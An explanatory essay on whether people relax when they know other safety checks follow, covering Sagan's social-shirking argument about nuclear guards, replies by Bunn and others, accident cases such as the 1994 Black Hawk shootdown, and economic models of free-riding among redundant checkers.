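# Do people relax when they know other safety checks follow?

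## What is a redundant safety check?

A redundant safety check repeats a check that someone else has made or will make on the same item. For example, before a nurse gives a child morphine, a second nurse recalculates the dose from the prescription and compares it with the amount in the syringe. If the first nurse has misplaced a decimal point, the second may notice before the child receives the drug. For the same reason, two radiologists read the same mammogram and two pilots monitor one autopilot.

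People who know that another check exists may check less carefully, although the practice of adding checks assumes that they don't. Each added check would then make the others somewhat worse, and the extra safety could shrink or even disappear. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites, and called the effect "social shirking". Psychologists have two older terms for its causes. Social loafing is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. Diffusion of responsibility is the weaker sense of duty to act that each person has when others could act too. Either could produce diluted vigilance, which is lower attention by a checker who knows that other checks exist.

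### The arithmetic

The case for redundancy comes from engineering. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was working out how to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. A system built this way could be more reliable than its parts.

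Human checking usually follows a looser rule, under which one person's alarm is enough. Suppose a checker finds 70% of the faults in a batch. The miss probability, the chance that the checker overlooks a fault that is present, is then 0.3. Two equally skilled checkers who work independently will both miss a given fault with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so together they find 91%. A third checker raises this to 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses these numbers to show why the principle appeals to safety managers. The second checker adds 21 percentage points and the third only 6.3, though each catches 70% of the faults that the earlier checkers missed.

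The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit body in the United States, makes the same argument for hospitals. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which a second check caught up to 95% of errors, enough to cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. But in one simulation that ISMP lists, nurses using a checklist without a specific prompt caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, which would cut a 10% error rate only to 8.5%.

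Engineers rely on this multiplication much more than hospitals do. If one component fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, two both fail with probability 0.00000001, but only if the components are independent. No laboratory could run tests long enough to observe a failure that rare, so, as Downer explains, manufacturers came to use the multiplication to demonstrate extreme reliability to regulators.

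### What independence requires

Two checks are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The probability that both checkers miss a fault is the probability that the first misses it, multiplied by the probability that the second misses it *given that the first did*. If the checks are independent, this second probability equals the second checker's ordinary miss probability. It may well be higher, because a fault that one person misses is often hard for other people to spot too.

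Analysts of nuclear plants have a standard way to allow for this. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, a handbook method from 1983, sorts pairs of human actions into five levels of dependence and supplies a formula for each. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one expression. If *k* is the ordinary chance of failing at the second action and *a* is the degree of dependence, running from 0 to 1, then the chance of failing at the second action after failing at the first is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. Applied to two checkers who each miss 30% of faults, the formula gives these results:

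| Level of dependence | Value of *a* | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Faults found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 30% | 91% |
| Low | 1/20 | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 40% | 88% |
| High | 1/2 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values of *a* and advised users to revise them, which nobody has done in general practice in over forty years. Their preliminary estimates, from student operators on a simulated reactor, range from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials and concerns successive actions by the same operator, so they are weak evidence about two separate checkers. I would treat the table only as a qualitative guide.

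Dependence in this sense also differs from slackness. If two checkers never communicate, but each finds 60% of faults instead of 70% because each knows about the other, their misses may still be statistically independent. Multiplying their miss rates would then still be valid, but together they would find 84% of faults instead of 91%. Knowing about a partner can therefore make a double check less effective even without any link between the particular faults that the two people miss.

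Cymek notes that in most workplaces that use redundancy, people know that the task is being done twice and that they are each other's backup. Knowing this need not make them lazier. An audience tends to improve performance on simple, well-practised tasks, some people try to outdo a colleague, and some work harder because they expect the colleague to do badly, which psychologists call social compensation. Only evidence can show which of these tendencies is strongest in a given setting.

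### Who checks when, and who sees what

In parallel redundancy, the checkers work at the same time, as two pilots do when both monitor an autopilot. In sequential redundancy, they work one after the other, as two radiologists do when they read the same X-rays.

A sequential check is blinded if the second checker does not see the first checker's result, and unblinded otherwise. Medication safety makes much the same distinction between an independent double check, in which the second nurse starts from scratch, and a primed double check, in which the second nurse has already heard or seen the first answer. ISMP's example of priming is a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" Priming seems to be the normal practice, at least where it has been studied closely. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*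 (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that 36 of the 3,563 doses that required a double check at an Australian children's hospital got an independent one.

Two people appear to catch errors more accurately when they check separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The result doesn't explain why, because partners who collaborate can rely on each other, talk each other into a mistake, or both.

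Some checks may never be fully independent. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a label and a prescription. The checker has to read one of them first, and that creates an expectation about the other. Counting pills is different because it produces new information, so a second person can count without knowing the first person's result and write the number down before comparing. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that procedures can limit the bias in comparisons, for instance by having nurses read the digits of an infusion rate from right to left, but cannot remove it. Their definition of a double check also includes one person making the same comparison twice, which is outside the problem considered here because there is no second checker to rely on.

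Blinding hides only the other checker's answer. A radiologist who reads a mammogram blind still knows that a colleague reads it too, so blinding alone does not rule out social loafing.

### Why the two checkers relax for different reasons

In a sequential check, the first checker knows that someone else will have a chance to catch whatever they miss, and at the end of a long shift that may be enough to make them shorten the inspection. Health services evidently see the risk. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* makes all staff responsible for checking their own work even when an independent second check follows. But if the second checker will see the first checker's result, the first checker also has a reason to be careful, because a colleague will find out how good the work was. Cymek expected first inspectors to keep up their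 effort in unblinded checking for this reason. Social loafing depends heavily on identifiability, the degree to which a result can be traced to the person who produced it.

The second checker has no later check to rely on, but has reason to think that little remains to be done, because someone competent has already looked. If the first checker's results are visible and mostly right, each new item adds to the impression that a thorough search would be wasted. That impression may be accurate. If 1,000 items contain ten faults and the first checker finds and corrects seven, the second checker has to go through all 1,000 items to find the other three.

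When neither person sees the other's work, these differences mostly disappear, and Cymek expected no large gap between the two positions. In an earlier experiment on error-checking, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), Conte and Jacobs found that a redundant system can make accountability either clearer or less clear. So even within one pair, whether people relax depends on each person's place in the sequence and on what information passes between them.

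### Five ways a second check can fail

People who describe failed double checks tend to give several explanations at once. Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, reviewed 991 reports of drug errors and interviewed 40 health professionals in a hospital in northern England. Errors had occurred despite double checks, and the interviews yielded four themes: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time. Only reduced responsibility is clearly about sharing the job. Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) similarly distinguish motivational from cognitive explanations of how pairs perform. Five mechanisms are worth separating because they would need different remedies.

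A checker may put in less effort because somebody else is checking too, which is called social loafing. For example, the checker may glance at a label instead of reading it.

A checker may anchor on the first answer. For example, a second nurse who has heard "5 units" may read the syringe as 5 units even if it holds a different dose. This can happen to someone who is trying hard, and the obvious protection is blinding, which means not telling the second checker the first answer.

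Deference to a senior colleague is a different problem, because the junior nurse may notice that the dose looks wrong but say nothing, or let the senior explain the doubt away. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists both juniors' reluctance to question a senior's preparation and the diffusion of responsibility between checkers. The two would look alike in an error report, since in both cases the patient got the wrong dose after two people had signed for it.

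Two checkers can also miss the same error because they share a blind spot, even if neither relaxes. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person's head, such as a slip in multiplication, from errors prompted by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely repeat the slip but may well misread the same label, however independently they work. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Downer's examples include the Ariane 5 rocket of 1996, whose guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which had already shut down for the same reason.

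Finally, attention declines when faults are rare. Breast screening finds about three to five cancers per thousand cases, and people searching for something that rare miss more of what is there, which Cymek calls the low-prevalence effect. It occurs even when a person works alone. A related cause is the expectation that comes from repetition. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, saw no point in going through the whole procedure for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse had relaxed because the dose had been right before, not because a colleague would also check it.

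The mechanisms also affect one another. When the first checker removes most of the faults, the second sees fewer of them and may become less attentive because faults are rare, not because responsibility is shared. An experiment can separate these causes by holding the number of faults constant, which is not possible with a hospital's incident file.

### Measuring effort and measuring results

To detect social loafing, researchers need to measure how hard people worked as well as how well they did. They can measure effort by the seconds spent on an item, the files opened or the instruments consulted, and outcomes mainly by the faults found and the false alarms raised. Cymek collected both kinds of data. Participants inspected blurred images that became sharp only where they moved a small window with the mouse, so the computer could log how much of each image they uncovered and for how long.

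Outcomes alone cannot show whether people put in less effort. Any of the five mechanisms could cause a low detection rate, and on an easy task effort could drop without lowering the rate. Studies of double reading in mammography have mostly counted cancers and false alarms, so where they found little benefit from a second reader, Cymek treats loafing as a speculative explanation. An inference of loafing is firmer when effort and outcomes fall together, as in Cymek's earlier experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), where people who shared a monitoring task made fewer cross-checks and found fewer failures. Effort measures can also mislead, since a shorter inspection may only be a more efficient one. A signature on a chart measures neither effort nor outcome, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a documented double check may not have been independent or attentive.

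Social loafing is by definition a shortfall against the same task done alone, so a study of it needs a comparison group of people who work alone and know it. Comparing first checkers with second checkers isn't enough, because both might have relaxed, or one might have sped up while the other took extra care. Comparing a pair's combined score with one person's tests whether the second check is worth having, but it can't rule out loafing, because each member of a pair can loaf a little and the pair can still find more faults than either would have found alone.

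## What did Scott Sagan argue about nuclear guards?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to pay for even more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in *Risk Analysis* with several replies, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. He wrote that leaders have to be seen to act after a disaster, even when nobody is sure of its causes, and that adding guards is the simplest thing to do. He objected that officials treated guards like spare machine parts, whose reliability does not depend on how many others there are, but he did not go so far as to recommend keeping guard forces the same size.

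The idea grew out of *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 book about accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces during the Cold War. One case concerns the radar at Thule in Greenland, which was there to detect Soviet missiles. A Soviet strike on the radar might have left the United States unable to see a larger attack coming, so the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead. If headquarters lost contact with Thule, it could ask the crew whether the base still existed. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) explains that if the aircraft had hit the radar, the Air Force would have lost both sources of information at once and might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun. The backup had created a new way for the whole warning system to fail. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never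 dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan blamed such problems on "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than on incompetence.

### Three ways that redundancy can backfire

The 2004 paper sorts the dangers into common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan's example of a common-mode error is the jet engine. An extra engine can keep an airliner flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the aircraft. As an illustration, he assumed that 40% of engine failures would disable every other engine. Downer gives a simpler version. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is then about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. According to Sagan, Boeing used the same kind of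 analysis, with realistic numbers, when it chose two engines for the 777.

A guard who works for the enemy is the equivalent of an exploding engine. If each recruit has a 1% chance of being an infiltrator, a force of five has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a force of twenty about 18%. Bunn and Sagan recount in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that Indian officials added security personnel at Indira Gandhi's residence in 1984 after death threats, and two of her own guards then killed her. One had served her for years and the other was a new addition. They also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

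Social shirking is the mechanism that matters most for redundant checks. Sagan thinks engineers overlooked it because of a "translation problem". Guards, inspectors and government agencies know about one another, unlike spare pumps or engines.

The cognitive scientist Don Norman supported the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), using the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed that year, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, and that fewer would have had a better chance of catching it. He may be right, but the number of reviewers alone can't establish this, because a hundred attentive people can miss a fault if none of them has the job of looking at the switches.

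Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a system seems safer. Sagan cites research showing that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His longest example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, is the space shuttle Challenger. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the secondary ring was supposed to hold if hot gas got past the primary one. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

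The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and habits had gradually made the risk look acceptable. Sagan replied that Vaughan's account doesn't explain why the managers followed the rules that night instead of asking for more time. One of the managers later said that they had considered what would happen if the primary ring moved too slowly, and that "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat". This is unusually direct evidence that people relied on a backup. But the backup was a piece of rubber, and the managers were deciding whether to launch, not inspecting the joint. The case therefore fits overcompensation, in which people accept more danger, better than shirking, in which they look less hard for it.

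### The shirking model

Sagan illustrated shirking with a small model in which a single guard is 75% effective. Each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with *n* guards, each one's effectiveness is *e* = 0.75 − 0.15(*n* − 1). If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards succeed or fail independently, the force stops it with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

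| Guards | Effectiveness of each guard | Effectiveness of the force | Effectiveness of the force without shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 98% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 99.98% |

Even when guards shirk this much, a second guard is worth having, although he adds 9 points instead of 19. A third makes the force very slightly worse. Four guards protect the site about as well as one, at four times the cost, and five do much worse than one.

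The model collapses at six guards because it subtracts a fixed number of points for each new guard, and any model that does this eventually reaches zero, however small the number. Sagan's figures of 75 and 15 were only illustrative. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* presents them as research findings about how often witnesses report crimes, but even if they were, they would describe witnesses, not trained guards on duty. The model also doesn't explain why guards slacken, although *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model written in response to Sagan, derives a similar result from each team member's incentive to free-ride.

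### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security at Harvard, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as independent components. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) added reasons why rapidly expanding a guard force might lower the quality of each guard. Managers may make existing guards work longer hours, rush background checks on new ones, or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all three had happened at some American plants since 2001. These problems differ from shirking, because a guard at the end of a double shift may be trying as hard as ever.

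Bunn mainly objected to the shape of the curve. If each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, instead of subtracting 15 points, two guards are 87% effective together, and the force peaks at about 92% with four or five. Its effectiveness then declines slowly, to 85% with ten guards and 70% with fifteen. If the multiplier is 0.95, six guards are more than 99% effective, and the force stays near 100% for every size that Bunn plotted. The original assumption was a reason not to hire a third guard, but a modest change to it justifies hiring several more.

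Bunn wrote that effectiveness under the 0.85 rule "never collapses", which is true of his chart, but the chart ends at fifteen guards, and the same formula gives an effectiveness of only 18% for thirty. He also called multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, so their experienced managers evidently don't believe that a handful of guards will become useless. This is evidence only of what the managers believe, and Sagan's point was that they may be wrong. Multiplication is still the more reasonable choice, since it is hard to see why a sixth guard would make the other five stop working altogether.

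Guards may also become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at American plants had told the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that terrorists would outgun them and that they and their colleagues would probably run. A force large enough to win might stand and fight. Bunn illustrated this with a curve on which a lone guard is 10% effective. Each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 up to the ninth, and by 0.95 from the tenth on. Nine guards are then almost certain to succeed together, although each is only 43% effective.

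A larger guard force also helps protect against traitors. It can require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. One traitor among five guards could decide a fight against three attackers, but probably not if there were twenty guards.

Nobody had the data to choose between these curves. Bunn pointed out that the true curve may differ between types of facility, countries and organisations, and that "effectiveness" means little until someone specifies the attackers. A force that reliably defeats three attackers may lose to ten, so extra guards who add almost nothing against a small attack may be needed against a large one. American regulators deal with this by setting a "design basis threat", the number and capabilities of attackers that a site must be able to defeat.

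Bunn suggested collecting evidence from the exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites, with both sides using equipment like that used in laser tag. Analysts could compare how guard forces of different sizes perform. But Bunn recognised that guards probably shirk less during these exercises because they know when one is taking place, so their performance is a poor guide to how they keep watch on an ordinary night. He also wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because he doubted that guard forces would seriously consider whether their own members shirked.

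The disagreement was narrower than the titles of the two papers suggest. Neither Sagan nor Bunn had shown that any particular site had too many or too few guards. In their later work together, they advised managers not to assume that adding guards automatically improves security, and not to rely on any single protective measure. They still favoured several layers of defence, provided the layers work.

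### Other replies and a simulation

George Apostolakis, an expert in the risk analysis of nuclear plants, argued in *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004) that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security, and that the sensible response to terrorism is to start by assessing the risks. One of his reasons was that a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job, so a second guard isn't a spare for the first. This is a good objection if the guards have to win a gun battle, but it has less force if they have to notice an intruder, because one guard who sees a figure on a camera can raise the alarm for everyone. The formula behind Sagan's table therefore fits watching for intruders better than fighting them, and most redundant checks also involve watching for problems.

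Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, was closer to Sagan's view. He thought the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe, and he wanted organisations to consider how people operate a system as well as how engineers design it. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman also distinguished two kinds of related failure that are both called "common-mode error". In one, a failure spreads from one component to the next, as when an exploding engine damages its neighbour. In the other, an outside cause strikes several components, as when volcanic ash chokes all four engines. The distinction matters because a barrier between the engines helps against the explosion but not the ash.

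*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later combined Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation where officials hire guards whenever security seems too low and keep hiring until it seems adequate. With shirking alone, this policy was wasteful but still worked, because the officials eventually hired enough guards to make up for the lost effort. Common-mode error, in the form of infiltrators, made security fall. Shirking made the fall worse, because officials responded to it by hiring more people, which gave infiltrators more openings. Overcompensation did not make security fall by itself, but it repeatedly returned the system to a point where infiltrators could do serious harm.

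These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In the equations, which Ghaffarzadegan published in an earlier conference version, ten fully effective guards are enough to protect the sites. Each guard's effectiveness drops to 70% with 12 guards, 60% with 15 and 55% with 20, but never lower. Because of that floor, enough hiring must eventually succeed, and the equations imply that about 17 guards do the work of ten fully effective ones. Smaller increases can do harm, though. Twelve guards at 70% do the work of only 8.4, so the eleventh and twelfth recruits leave the force weaker than it was with ten. Whether shirking "backfires" in this model depends on whether officials stop at 12 guards or continue to 17, and an organisation with a fixed budget might well stop at 12.

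The model's assumption about infiltrators is equally strong. The chance that any given guard is an infiltrator is set at 0.05% when managers can supervise everyone, and at 1% when the force is 20% too large for them. Ghaffarzadegan concludes that supervision should grow with the guard force, which restores security in the simulation. The advice is sensible, but the simulation can't be used to measure how much real guards shirk, because the modeller decided in advance how much the simulated guards would.

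### Do real failures fit the argument?

Accident investigations can show that a check failed, and sometimes that someone was relying on another check, but they can rarely show that the same person would have been more careful without it. They also leave out every case where a second check worked, so they can't show whether redundancy helps on balance.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Several safeguards should have prevented this. Electronic equipment could identify friendly aircraft, the pilots had to identify a target by sight, and the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled traffic in the area, knew the helicopters were there.

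In *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the Air Force's investigation. The fighter pilots twice told the AWACS crew about radar contacts they could not identify, and nobody on the AWACS mentioned the Black Hawks. Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing their markings. The lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman did not tell him that he couldn't positively identify them. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter.

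The wingman's silence was a failure of a redundant check, but it may not have been shirking. He may have trusted the leader's judgement, deferred to his authority, or misunderstood the question, and the investigators' summary of causes does not establish which. The AWACS officers' answers suggest shirking more strongly. According to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, when investigators asked them who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, one said that he honestly didn't know, and another answered, "No one is responsible."

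The investigators also found that the crew did not believe controlling Army helicopters was their job at all. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which people each think a colleague will do a task they share. The official chain of causes begins with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and includes its failure to coordinate Army helicopters with Air Force flights. Officials told GAO about poor discipline among F-15 pilots and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, which one official thought might explain the haste to shoot. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, use the case to test a theory that explains accidents by inadequate control at every level of an organisation. On balance, the shootdown is better evidence of badly assigned duties than of people relaxing because others were also checking.

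In August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crews believed the missiles carried no nuclear warheads, and the Air Force took about 36 hours to discover the mistake. Its rules required several groups to verify what the missiles contained. Investigators found that the crew in the storage area had not examined them properly, that the crew who collected them had skipped the check, and that the aircraft's navigator had inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which had no nuclear warheads.

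Shirking would produce this pattern in a sequential check, because every group after the first had reason to think that somebody had already looked. But the Air Force blamed a general decline in respect for its weapons-handling rules. The flight was also one of a series of similar transfers, so the crews may have expected harmless missiles because earlier loads had been harmless. Even the first group, which had no earlier check to trust, skipped its own. Several omissions in a row show that the checks were not independent, but they don't show that each crew was relying on the others.

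In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores much of America's highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at it. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards inside had heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers. Some cameras had been broken for months, and frequent false alarms had made alarms easy to discount.

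The guards who ignored the noise wrongly attributed it to something harmless, and they could have made the same mistake working alone. There are clearer signs that managers relied on other safeguards. The inspector general criticised the site for depending too much on "compensatory measures", such as using patrols to cover for broken equipment. Knowing that a patrol could cover for a broken camera made it easier to leave the camera unrepaired, which is closer to Sagan's overcompensation than to social shirking.

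The 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas, where Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people, is a clearer case of people counting on one another. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force had known about his emails to a foreign extremist, but Bunn and Sagan report that each wrongly thought the other was monitoring his further messages. They apply the term "social shirking" to a different failure, in which officers at his previous post avoided the trouble of acting against him because he would soon be another base's problem. They attribute the gap in monitoring to faulty information systems and misunderstandings between the offices, so the officials there may have been misinformed rather than careless.

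## How much slack would cancel a second check?

Nobody had the data to settle how quickly guards slacken, but arithmetic shows how far they would have to slacken before a second one was useless. Suppose again that one checker working alone finds 70% of faults and misses 30%. A pair does no better if 30% of faults get past both partners. If the partners are equally good and their misses are independent, each must miss √0.3, or about 55%, of faults and find about 45%. Each would have to lose more than a third of their usual detection rate to cancel the benefit of the second check.

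Both partners would have to slacken. If one keeps finding 70%, the pair finds at least 70% even when the other does nothing. They needn't slacken equally, since a partner who finds 60% and one who finds 25% also find 70% between them.

Very good checkers can slip less before the benefit of a second check disappears. If one person alone finds 99% of faults, a pair does no better than that person once each partner's rate falls to 90%. That is a small drop in faults found, but it means each partner misses ten times as many as before.

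### Why the pair's result doesn't reveal shirking

The break-even point also depends on whether the partners tend to miss the same faults. If each misses a fault with probability *m*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss it with probability *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*). For *m* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195, so the pair finds 80.5% of faults. This matches the figure for "high" dependence in the THERP table, because the handbook's degree of dependence equals the correlation when the checkers are equally good. At this correlation, a fall in each partner's detection rate from 70% to about 58% is enough to cancel the second check.

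But two checkers who miss things independently, and have each slipped from finding 70% to finding 56%, also find 80.5% together. A manager who knows only the pair's total can't tell whether the checkers slackened or whether they worked as hard as ever and were fooled by the same things. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, explain how such shared mistakes can happen among nuclear plant operators, who keep acting on a misreading of a situation until new information makes them question it. Using a different crew, or waiting a long time, doesn't guarantee independence, because the whole organisation may share the same assumptions.

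Recording who found what helps to tell the two cases apart. If two partners search separately and keep their own lists, about 74% of the faults found will be on both lists in the correlated case, and only 39% in the slack case. The lower overlap still doesn't prove that anyone shirked, since each partner may never find more than 56% of faults. If the first checker corrects faults before passing the item on, the second can't find them, so there is no overlap to count.

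Downer notes that engineers can measure how often two parts fail together by testing them as a single system. Testing people together still requires a baseline error rate for people working alone, and a baseline free of other influences can be hard to get. Yang and Park, for example, assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action by their reactor operators, so they had to take the baseline error rate of 0.1% from another method.

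### Cheng's model

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, the economist Lian Cheng modeled how much a self-interested checker would slacken. Cheng assumed that *n* people check the same system independently and that each incurs a penalty *B* if a fault gets past all of them. Checking takes effort *c*(*m*), which rises as the checker's probability *m* of missing a fault falls.

Let *p* be the chance that there is a fault, and *M* the chance that all the other checkers would miss it. Each checker then chooses *m* to make

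*p* × *m* × *M* × *B* + *c*(*m*)

as small as possible. The first term is the expected penalty and the second is the cost of effort. At the best choice, a little more care costs exactly as much as it saves, so *pMB* = −*c*′(*m*). If everyone makes the same choice, *M* is *m*ⁿ⁻¹, and the condition becomes

*p* *m*ⁿ⁻¹ *B* = −*c*′(*m*).

An extra checker makes the left side smaller, because there is now one more person who might catch the fault. Care is worth less to each individual, so everyone takes less of it. Multiplying both sides by *m* and dividing by *B* gives the chance that the system fails:

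*p* *m*ⁿ = −*m* *c*′(*m*) / *B*.

The number of checkers appears on the right-hand side only through its effect on *m*, so whether an extra checker helps depends on the shape of the cost function. Cheng expressed this as an elasticity, the percentage by which the marginal cost of care falls when the miss probability rises by 1%. Extra checkers make failure less likely only if the elasticity is greater than 1. In that case, a little slackening greatly reduces the marginal cost of care, so people stop slackening early.

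Two examples show how much this matters. Suppose first that the cost is *k* ln(1/*m*), where *k* is a constant. This describes a search in which every minute costs the same and turns up the same share of the faults still hidden. The elasticity is exactly 1, and the chance of failure is *k*/*B* for any number of checkers. If 10% of items are faulty, the penalty *B* is 100 and *k* is 3, a lone checker finds 70% of the faults and lets 3% of all items through with a fault. Two checkers find 45% each, which is the break-even point, and still let 3% through. Ten checkers find 11% each, with the same result. Each member of a pair searches for half as long as a lone checker would, so the second person adds a salary but doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through.

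Now suppose that the cost is *k*(1/*m* − 1), so that each minute of searching finds less than the one before. The elasticity is 2, and the condition becomes *m*ⁿ⁺¹ = *k*/(*pB*). If *k* is set so that a lone checker again finds 70%, two checkers find 55% each and 80% together. Adding checkers always raises the total, but never above 91%, which is what two checkers would find if neither slackened.

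There is a less happy possibility. If the cost is 2*k*(1 − √*m*), later minutes are more productive than earlier ones, the elasticity is one half, and a second checker does harm. (Cheng's model requires perfect checking to be infinitely expensive. This function breaks that rule, but making the cost shoot up close to perfection would not change the numbers here.)

| Checkers | Found if nobody slackens | Found if later minutes yield less | Found if every minute yields the same share | Found if later minutes yield more |
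|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| 3 | 97% | 84% | 70% | 51% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 89% | 70% | 47% |

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) arrives at the same condition using a model of voters who can each search for a fact and who share it if they find it. As with a redundant check, one person's success benefits everybody. In the model, when people have more contacts, more of them learn facts that tend to turn up early in a search, such as how a politician voted, but fewer learn facts that take a long time to find, such as whether the politician is corrupt. By the same reasoning, adding a second checker is probably a safer choice for spotting a wrong label than for finding a subtle design flaw, which may only become visible after hours of studying the design.

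### When one partner does all the work

Cheng considered only the outcome in which all the checkers behave alike, but there are other equilibria when every minute of searching yields the same share of faults. In an equilibrium, neither partner can do better by changing their behaviour alone. If one partner searches as thoroughly as a lone checker would, the other gains nothing by searching. If the other is idle, the first does best to keep searching. One person working while the other is idle is therefore an equilibrium, and so is any split in which the pair together finds 70% of the faults.

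When later minutes yield more, it is also an equilibrium for one person to work while the other idles. This is safer, because the pair finds 70%, compared with 55% when both search half-heartedly.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models such divisions of labour, with teams of programmers and system administrators in mind. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the person who gains the most relative to how hard they find the work does all of it, and everyone else free-rides. Adding more people leaves reliability unchanged if they are all identical, as in Cheng's model with a steady search. If they differ, a larger team can be more reliable because it is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy.

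Even that person does too little, because he ignores the losses a failure would cause his colleagues. In the steady-search example, a pair that considered both partners' penalties would find 85% of faults instead of 70%. Varian's solution is to fine the person who can prevent failures most easily, by the amount that others lose from a failure.

Varian also found that checkers working in sequence are never more reliable than checkers working simultaneously. Suppose one checker cares enough to find 80% of faults if left alone, and the other would find 70%. If they work at the same time, the more careful one does all the work and finds 80%. If the careful one goes first, he can do nothing and leave the other to find 70%, which suits him better than doing the work himself. Varian advises letting the person with less at stake go first.

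This result assumes that the second person can see how much effort the first has made. In practice, a second checker usually sees only which faults the first marked. An item with no faults marked looks the same whether the first checker searched thoroughly or not at all, so each may leave the work to the other.

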